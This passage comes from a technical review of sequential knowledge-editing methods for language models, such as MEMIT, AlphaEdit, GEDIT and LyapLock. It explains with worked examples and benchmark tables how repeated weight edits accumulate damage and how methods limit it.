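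The comparison also can't show whether edits distorted what the matrix already did or only strengthened other directions. Suppose an edit to the matrix with strengths 3 and 1 raises the second strength to 5. The dominant direction is now (0, 1), at right angles to the old one, yet the matrix still maps (1, 0) to the same output. If edits make a matrix ten times as large, its dominant directions will mostly be those of the edits, whether or not the original ones are preserved.

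Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on real edits by removing the part of each update that involved the dominant directions. This greatly reduced the damage, but it also held the norm of the GPT-J matrix to 163 instead of 20,947. The benefit could therefore have come from protecting those directions or from limiting the matrix's growth. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could scale ordinary updates down to the size of the filtered ones and check whether this reduces the damage as much.

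### Small edits along low-variance directions

Ren and colleagues look at the outputs of a layer instead of its weights. They collect the outputs for n inputs and find the singular directions of that collection. Along some directions the outputs vary a great deal from one input to the next, and along others they hardly vary at all. The typical size of the output along a direction is σ/√n, where σ is that direction's strength. If an edit shifts the output by c along the direction, the relative change is

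R = |c| / (σ/√n)

Suppose an edit shifts the output by 0.1 along each of two directions, where the typical sizes are 10 and 0.01. The relative changes are 0.01 and 10, so the shift is negligible along the first direction but ten times the usual signal along the second. In layer 30 of a Llama 3.1 model, the largest strength was about 128 million times the smallest, and a single edit often pushed R above 1 in many directions.

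In the worst case, every edit pushes the same way and R grows in proportion to the number of edits, so 100 edits have 100 times the effect of one. If the pushes are unrelated, 100 edits have only about ten times the effect. The calculation also assumes fixed directions, but Ren and colleagues found that the low-variance directions drift rapidly as edits accumulate, so the formula soon stops describing the model. They expect the real damage to be worse than the formula predicts.

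As evidence that this matters for behaviour, they report a rank correlation between R and the model's scores during a series of edits. A correlation of −1 means that the score falls every time R rises.

| Method | New answers | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions | Reasoning from the edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | −0.96 | −0.42 | −0.73 | −0.81 |
| ROME | −0.86 | −0.86 | −0.91 | −0.86 |
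| WISE | −0.77 | −0.08 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The correlations are strong for MEMIT and ROME and absent for AlphaEdit. Judging by the reported p-values, each is based on only nine measurements. Anything that rises steadily during a series of edits, including the norm of the weights and the number of edits, will also correlate with falling scores. Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis, and they don't claim that the low-variance directions carry anything important.

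A very large relative change in the low-variance directions of a layer's output may do no harm if later layers don't use those directions. Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since random changes to the weakest directions of the weights had little effect. But the weakest directions of a weight matrix are different from the low-variance directions of a layer's output, so the two findings don't flatly contradict each other. A direct test would be to add shifts of equal size along high-variance and low-variance output directions. For now, there is stronger evidence for damage through the dominant directions than through the low-variance ones.

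### What affects how fast damage builds up

A count of edits is hard to interpret without the batch size, because "10,000 sequential edits" can mean 10,000 changes to the weights or 100 changes with 100 facts each. MEMIT updated Llama 3 about ten times, with 100 facts in each update, without much harm. Batches should help in principle, because MEMIT can account for interference between facts that it edits together. The published series of edits don't isolate this benefit, because they also differ in the model and the facts.

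The choice of model matters as much as the method. MEMIT nearly tripled Llama 2's perplexity within 107 ordinary edits made one at a time, while GPT-J withstood about 1,400. After 10,000 edits made in batches, Llama 2 still passed the lenient test on 81% of them, while Llama 3 scored at chance, so a newer model does not necessarily withstand editing better. Among the code models, A-GRACE ruined CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder but left CodeQwen almost unharmed on unrelated problems.

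The success rate also depends on when researchers test the edits. If they test each edit right after making it, rather than at the end of the series, the rate won't reflect any later forgetting.

### How far this applies to one fault

When a loop repairs one fault over several rounds, every round uses the same key as long as the loop edits the same layer and the earlier layers don't change. In the rank-one formula, each edit is then a column vector multiplied by the same row vector, (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, so all the rounds add up to a single rank-one edit. By contrast, editing a thousand unrelated facts with different keys can produce a change of rank 1,000. Even if the loop moves between layers and the keys change, ten rounds add at most ten rank-one changes.

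In a successful repair loop, the gap between the model's current and desired behavior shrinks with each round, so later edits should be smaller than the first. A series of edits to unrelated facts lacks this advantage because each new fact starts with a full-sized gap. The slow build-up of damage over hundreds of such edits is therefore weak evidence against a short repair loop, especially for an image classifier with a Trojan, which none of these studies tested.

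Even a short loop of repairs can seriously harm a model. Ren and colleagues tested models on mathematical reasoning after ten edits and again after 100. After ten, average accuracy had fallen by 2.74 points with ROME, by 8.37 with a method called RECT, and to zero with MEND. After 100, it was close to zero with ROME and RECT too, but had fallen only slightly with AlphaEdit. The drop after ten edits with RECT exceeds every budget that Yang, Akhtar and colleagues set for their repairs. These edits changed different facts, but the collapse of Llama 2 in the second round of MEMIT shows that repeating the same edits can be just as harmful.

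The size of each update may be the most useful warning sign from the long series. In the ROME series, the edits that disabled the model moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. An engineer can calculate that distance before accepting an edit, without any test data.

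## Limiting the damage over a long series of repairs

An engineer who expects to make many repairs can restrict what each edit may change, set an overall limit for the series, or leave the original weights unchanged and store the corrections elsewhere.

| Approach | What it protects | What it costs | Facts written in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict each edit | Chosen directions in a layer's inputs or weights | Some facts become harder to write | 4,000 to 20,000 |
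| Budget the series | A layer's outputs on ordinary text, on average | New edits get weaker when the budget runs short | 20,000 |
| Store corrections outside | All the original weights | Storage, and a check on every question for a matching correction | 2,000 |

Most of the tests use CounterFact, a set of invented facts (for example, that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English), or ZsRE, a set of questions and answers. Many of the tests write 100 facts per update.

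### Projecting edits away from protected knowledge

AlphaEdit, by Fang and colleagues, looks for directions that the keys of ordinary text hardly use, and confines every edit to them. A projection matrix P keeps the part of a key that lies along those directions and removes the rest. For a single fact with key k\* and gap r = v\* − Wk\*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, write the edit as

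Δ = r k\*ᵀP (k\*k\*ᵀP + μI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and μ is a positive number that holds the edit back. This simplifies to

Δ = r (Pk\*)ᵀ / (‖Pk\*‖² + μ)

It is still a rank-one edit, with Pk\* in place of C⁻¹k\*.

In the earlier example, the layer returns its input unchanged, but the key k\* = (1, 0) should produce (3, 0), so the gap is (2, 0). Suppose the output for (0.6, 0.8) has to stay the same. Removing the part of k\* that points in the direction of (0.6, 0.8) leaves Pk\* = (0.64, −0.48), whose squared length is 0.64. If μ is close to zero, the edit adds (2, 0) to the output for k\* and nothing to the output for (0.6, 0.8). With μ = 0.16, the edit closes 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16), or 80%, of the gap.

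Like C, the projection protects only what the sample of ordinary text contains. A fact whose key lies entirely along a protected direction can't be edited, because Pk\* is then zero. Real layers have few directions that ordinary text never uses, so the engineer has to choose a cut-off below which a direction counts as unused, and edits still disturb the protected outputs slightly.

In a series of edits, AlphaEdit, unlike ROME and MEMIT, adds the keys of earlier edits to the matrix in brackets, so that later edits disturb the earlier ones less.

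### Filtering out the dominant directions

AlphaEdit protects directions in a layer's inputs. REVIVE, the filter that Zhang and colleagues tested, protects the dominant singular directions of the original weights instead. It works with any method that adds a change to the weights:

1. List the singular directions of the original matrix from strongest to weakest.
2. Protect the smallest number of them whose strengths make up a chosen share of the total.
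3. Split the edit into parts, each of which links one input direction to one output direction.
4. Delete every part in which either direction is protected.

Suppose a matrix has strengths of 3 and 1 along its two coordinates, and the chosen share is 70%. The first direction makes up 75% of the total strength, so the filter protects it. For an edit with the rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4), the filter removes everything except the 0.4. For the key (0.6, 0.8), the full edit changes the output by (0.46, 0.50), while the filtered edit changes it by (0, 0.32). The filter can therefore prevent an edit from producing its intended output, and none of the four steps corrects for that.

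The filter still helped a great deal in practice. When Zhang and colleagues wrote 10,000 ZsRE facts into Llama 3 in rounds of 100, MEMIT with the filter gave the new answer 83.45% of the time, whereas MEMIT alone degraded rapidly. They also report series of up to 20,000 edits.

SPHERE uses nearly the same filter but derives it from a different theory. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, scale every row of a weight matrix to length one, so that each row is a point on a sphere. They compute the matrix's hyperspherical energy, which is high when the points bunch together. If each pair of points adds 1/distance² to the energy, two rows at right angles add 0.5 and two rows 10 degrees apart add about 33. In series of 5,000 edits, performance dropped when the energy changed quickly.

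They also prove that, for small edits and a simplified set of inputs, the disturbance to a layer's outputs is at least

(change in energy / K)²

where K depends on the original weights. This is a lower bound, so a large change in energy implies damage, but a small one doesn't rule it out. Turning all the rows together, for example, leaves the energy the same and changes the outputs.

SPHERE multiplies each edit by I − αUUᵀ, where the columns of U are the main directions of the matrix's rows, which are also its dominant input directions. With α = 1, SPHERE removes the parts of the edit along these directions, as the input half of REVIVE's filter does. A smaller α weakens those parts without removing them. SPHERE's success is therefore at least as much evidence for protecting the dominant directions as it is for the energy theory.

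Liu, Gu and colleagues added SPHERE to AlphaEdit and wrote 15,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3, 100 at a time. The scores are from strict tests.

| Model | New answers | Reworded questions | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.5% | 0.4% | 18.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 4.4% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| AlphaEdit with SPHERE | 52.9% | 32.1% | 5.0% |

The model with SPHERE kept its scores on four general tasks but lost almost three quarters of its correct answers about neighbouring facts. Testing only the general tasks would have missed that damage. The filter took only about 3% of the editing time in a test with MEMIT on Llama 3. On another model, Qwen2.5, the researchers stopped at 5,000 facts because further edits caused severe collapse.

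### Rotating the weights

Repeated additions can make a weight matrix grow. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, avoid this by multiplying the matrix instead:

W' = RW

R is an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect a layer's outputs but never stretch them. The norm of W and all its singular strengths therefore stay the same, however many edits follow. Their method, MOSE, chooses the R that minimises

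λ‖RWK − WK‖² + ‖RWK₁ − V₁‖²

K holds the existing keys, K₁ the keys to be edited and V₁ their new values. The first term preserves the old outputs, the second writes the new facts, and λ sets the balance between them. One singular value decomposition gives the exact solution.

A rotation preserves length, so it can turn an output of (3, 4) into (5, 0), which also has length 5, but not into (10, 0). Some edits will therefore not fully reach their target, whatever value of λ the engineer chooses.

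A constant norm doesn't guarantee that the model still works well either. Xu, Ma and colleagues showed that a series of random rotations also leaves the norm unchanged, but random rotations would scramble the layer's outputs. The term that protects old outputs must therefore be a large part of what keeps the model working.

In a test of 4,000 CounterFact facts written into Llama 3 one at a time, MOSE scored 98.9% on the edits, 98.6% on reworded questions and 89.7% on preserving unrelated answers, compared with 90.2%, 82.6% and 78.3% for AlphaEdit. An edit took 18.6 seconds, about as long as with AlphaEdit and one and a half times as long as with ROME. MOSE also picks a layer for each fact and edits that layer and its two neighbours. A version that edited the same layer every time did worse, so the rotation doesn't explain all of the advantage.

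### Protecting a core and adjusting each edit

Liu, Liu and colleagues also propose their own method, GEDIT. They collect ten million keys from ordinary text and find the smallest set of directions that accounts for most of the variation among them, typically 85% to 90%. GEDIT allows no change along these directions.

It also adjusts μ for every fact. In AlphaEdit's formula, an edit closes this share of the gap:

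E / (1 + E), with E = ‖Pk\*‖² / μ

Suppose two keys have ‖Pk\*‖² of 0.64 and 0.04. With μ fixed at 0.16, the first edit closes 80% of its gap and the second only 20%. GEDIT chooses μ so that a similar measure, E, has the same value for every fact. If that value is 2, each edit closes two thirds of its gap. Compared with a fixed μ, this strengthens the edits for hard facts and reduces the disturbance from easy ones.

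Liu, Liu and colleagues tested the methods on 10,000 CounterFact facts written one at a time, which is harder on a model than writing them in batches. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit had failed by 2,000 facts, and after all 10,000 it scored zero on new answers, reworded questions and unrelated facts. The next table gives GEDIT's results on the same model at earlier points in the series, with the unedited model's score in brackets.

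| Facts written | New answers | Reworded questions | Neighbouring facts | Film-review test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98.4% | 68.4% | 20.6% (21.3%) | 96.0% (96.5%) |
| 5,000 | 96.4% | 67.8% | 15.0% (21.6%) | 94.0% (96.5%) |

After 10,000 facts, the model still gave the new answer to 64.7% of reworded questions. Its score on MMLU fell from 62% to 58%, though some of that may be chance because only 200 questions were used. GEDIT prevented collapse but not gradual damage. The model had lost almost a third of its correct answers about neighbouring facts by 5,000 edits, and on GPT-J the score fell from 14.3% to 6.1% over the full series.

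The researchers also added each half of GEDIT to other methods. With GEDIT's protected core in place of its own, AlphaEdit wrote 77.8% of the 10,000 facts into Llama 3, up from zero. Adjusting μ alone only postponed its collapse from 2,000 facts to 5,000. For HSE, a version of MEMIT that protects earlier edits, adjusting μ prevented the collapse, while the new account of ordinary keys postponed it. This is good evidence that the choice of protected directions matters, but no single choice prevented collapse in every method.

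Liu, Liu and colleagues found another sign that the direction of a disturbance matters as well as its size. At some points, GEDIT disturbed the layer's outputs more overall than HSE did, yet it preserved unrelated answers better.

On one graphics processor, GEDIT took about 12 hours to write the 10,000 facts, or 4.3 seconds each. The size of the core needs tuning. On GPT-J, GEDIT wrote about 10 percentage points more of the facts with a core covering 90% of the variation than with one covering 85% or 95%. That core takes up 9,773 of the layer's 16,384 directions. This leaves 6,611 directions for 10,000 facts, so the new keys have to overlap.

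AlphaEdit's failure here is hard to reconcile with Xu, Ma and colleagues' results, in which it still scored 90.2% after 4,000 single edits to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3. Liu, Liu and colleagues used the version trained to follow instructions and stored its weights in a low-precision format that can round small changes away. Either difference might explain the conflicting results. An engineer choosing between these methods should test them on the model that needs repairing.

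### A budget for the whole series

Restricting each edit doesn't cap the total damage. *LyapLock* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) sets a limit on damage across the whole series and makes later edits more cautious when the damage exceeds it.

Their preservation loss, L, is the squared difference between the edited layer's outputs and the original ones, on keys collected from Wikipedia. Because the comparison is always with the original model, L measures the damage from all edits so far and doesn't reset after each one. D is the highest average value of L that the engineer will accept. A running debt, Z, records how far the series has overspent:

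new Z = the larger of Z + a(L − D) and Z₀

Z₀ is the starting value, and Z can't fall below it, so a good stretch doesn't earn credit for later. At each step, the method finds the edit that minimises

V × (edit loss) + aZ × L

The edit loss measures how far the new and earlier facts are from their intended values. V is the weight on writing those facts, and aZ is the weight on preserving everything else. Wang, Zhou and colleagues set V = 1, a = 1/√D and Z₀ = √D, so both weights start at 1.

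Suppose D is 100, which makes a = 0.1 and Z₀ = 10. The losses in this example are invented.

| Step | Weight on preservation | Preservation loss, L | Debt afterwards, Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 80 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 150 | 15 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 120 | 17 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 60 | 13 |

The loss at step 1 is under the limit, so the debt would fall to 8, but the floor keeps it at 10. At step 2 the loss exceeds the limit by 50, which adds 5 to the debt. The heavier weight then pulls the layer back towards its original outputs, and by step 4 the loss is below the limit. The fifth edit would start with a weight of 1.3.

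Step 2 exceeded the limit by half, and the average over the four steps is 102.5, also above D. Neither breaks the guarantee, which covers only the long-run average. Wang, Zhou and colleagues prove that this average stays within D if the debt divided by the number of steps shrinks to zero, but they don't prove that this happens. If the debt in the example grew by 1 at every step, the average loss would be 110. That could happen, since the edit loss includes every earlier fact and may keep growing with the series. In their tests, though, the loss stayed within the limit over 10,000 facts.

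The limit applies to a layer's outputs, which are only a proxy for what the model can do. The table shows scores for Llama 3 on CounterFact, with 100 facts edited at a time. The scores come from lenient tests that compare two answers, so they can't be compared with GEDIT's.

| Facts written | New answers | Reworded questions | Neighbouring facts | Neighbouring facts with AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
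| None | 7.0% | 9.4% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| 2,000 | 99.9% | 93.6% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| 5,000 | 99.2% | 90.6% | 73.8% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 81.7% | 69.0% | 53.0% |

LyapLock did much better than AlphaEdit, and the model kept its scores on six general language tasks even after 20,000 facts had been edited. But its accuracy on neighbouring facts kept falling while the loss was within its limit, so an engineer who has promised to lose no more than 2 points of accuracy still has to measure accuracy directly.

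Wang, Zhou and colleagues also chose the value of D by trial and error, setting it at 60 times the loss after one edit. Raising D from 20 to 100 times that loss increased the share of new answers the model gave from 84.6% to 96.8%, but lowered its score on neighbouring facts from 72.5% to 67.4%. Editing took about two seconds per fact on Llama 3.

### Keeping corrections outside the model

GRACE stores each correction as an internal state paired with its replacement, and WISE trains a separate block of weights to hold corrections. Both leave the original weights unchanged, so a question that triggers no correction gets the same answer as before.

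Storage is the smaller drawback. If a GRACE entry consists of two lists of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, 10,000 entries take about 164 megabytes, roughly 1% of the size of an 8-billion-weight model. A copy of one feed-forward matrix from Llama 3 takes about 117 megabytes, however many facts it holds.

Recognising when a correction applies is harder. Suppose the stored state is (1, 0). A rewording of the question produces (0.6, 0.8), at a distance of 0.89 from the stored state, and an unrelated question produces (0.8, 0.6), at 0.63. Any distance threshold wide enough to apply the correction to the rewording also applies it to the unrelated question.

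Liu, Liu and colleagues compared these methods on Llama 3 after 2,000 single CounterFact edits, using strict tests.

| Method | New answers | Reworded questions | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.3% | 0.5% | 21.3% |
| GRACE | 96.2% | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| WISE | 82.3% | 47.4% | 20.1% |
| GEDIT | 98.4% | 68.4% | 20.6% |

GRACE protected neighbouring facts but rarely applied a correction to a reworded question. WISE handled rewording better but missed more of the edits themselves. GEDIT did best on both rewording and the edits themselves, and did no more damage over the 2,000 edits tested. Its damage grew after that, and outside memories may well be safer in a longer series, but the comparison is too short to show it. They also slow the model down, because it has to look for a matching correction, or run an extra block of weights, whenever it answers.

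REPAIR adds feedback and merging to this design. The feedback lets it replace a failing copy of part of a layer, so it repairs the memory iteratively. Merging the copies saves space, but it can bring back the interference that separate copies avoid. For example, if one copy raises a weight by 0.4 and another lowers it by 0.4, a plain average cancels both corrections.

### Continue, roll back or retrain

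Editing can reasonably continue as long as new repairs work, a sample of old ones still holds, and the total loss against the original model stays within budget. Saving up repairs and applying them together can help. Liu, Liu and colleagues used HSE to write 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J. The model gave 26.7% of the new answers when they wrote the facts one at a time and 82.4% when they wrote them in batches of 20. AlphaEdit did about equally well either way on that model, so the benefit depends on the method.

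Rolling back a model is suited to sudden damage. If one update is far larger than usual, or a score drops sharply after it, the engineer can restore the last good copy and leave out that repair. The correction could go into an external memory instead, where it can't affect the weights and is easy to delete when the fact changes again.

When damage builds up gradually, undoing a single edit won't repair it. Going back to a version early enough to recover the lost ability would also remove many useful repairs. The engineer could instead return to the original model and apply all the corrections that are still needed in one batch, leaving out any that later ones have replaced. This takes far less compute than retraining and avoids the damage that builds up from repeated updates, though a very large batch can do damage too.

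If that also exceeds the budget, the engineer should retrain on the collected corrections, mixed with ordinary data. In Wang, Zhou and colleagues' test, simple fine-tuning on 10,000 facts matched LyapLock on new answers, at 94.0%, but its score on neighbouring facts fell to 38.2%, compared with 69.0% for LyapLock. The main comparisons in these papers don't include retraining the original model on all the corrections at once, so they don't show how many edits justify retraining. To keep every option open, the engineer should save the original weights and a list of all corrections, with test questions for each.
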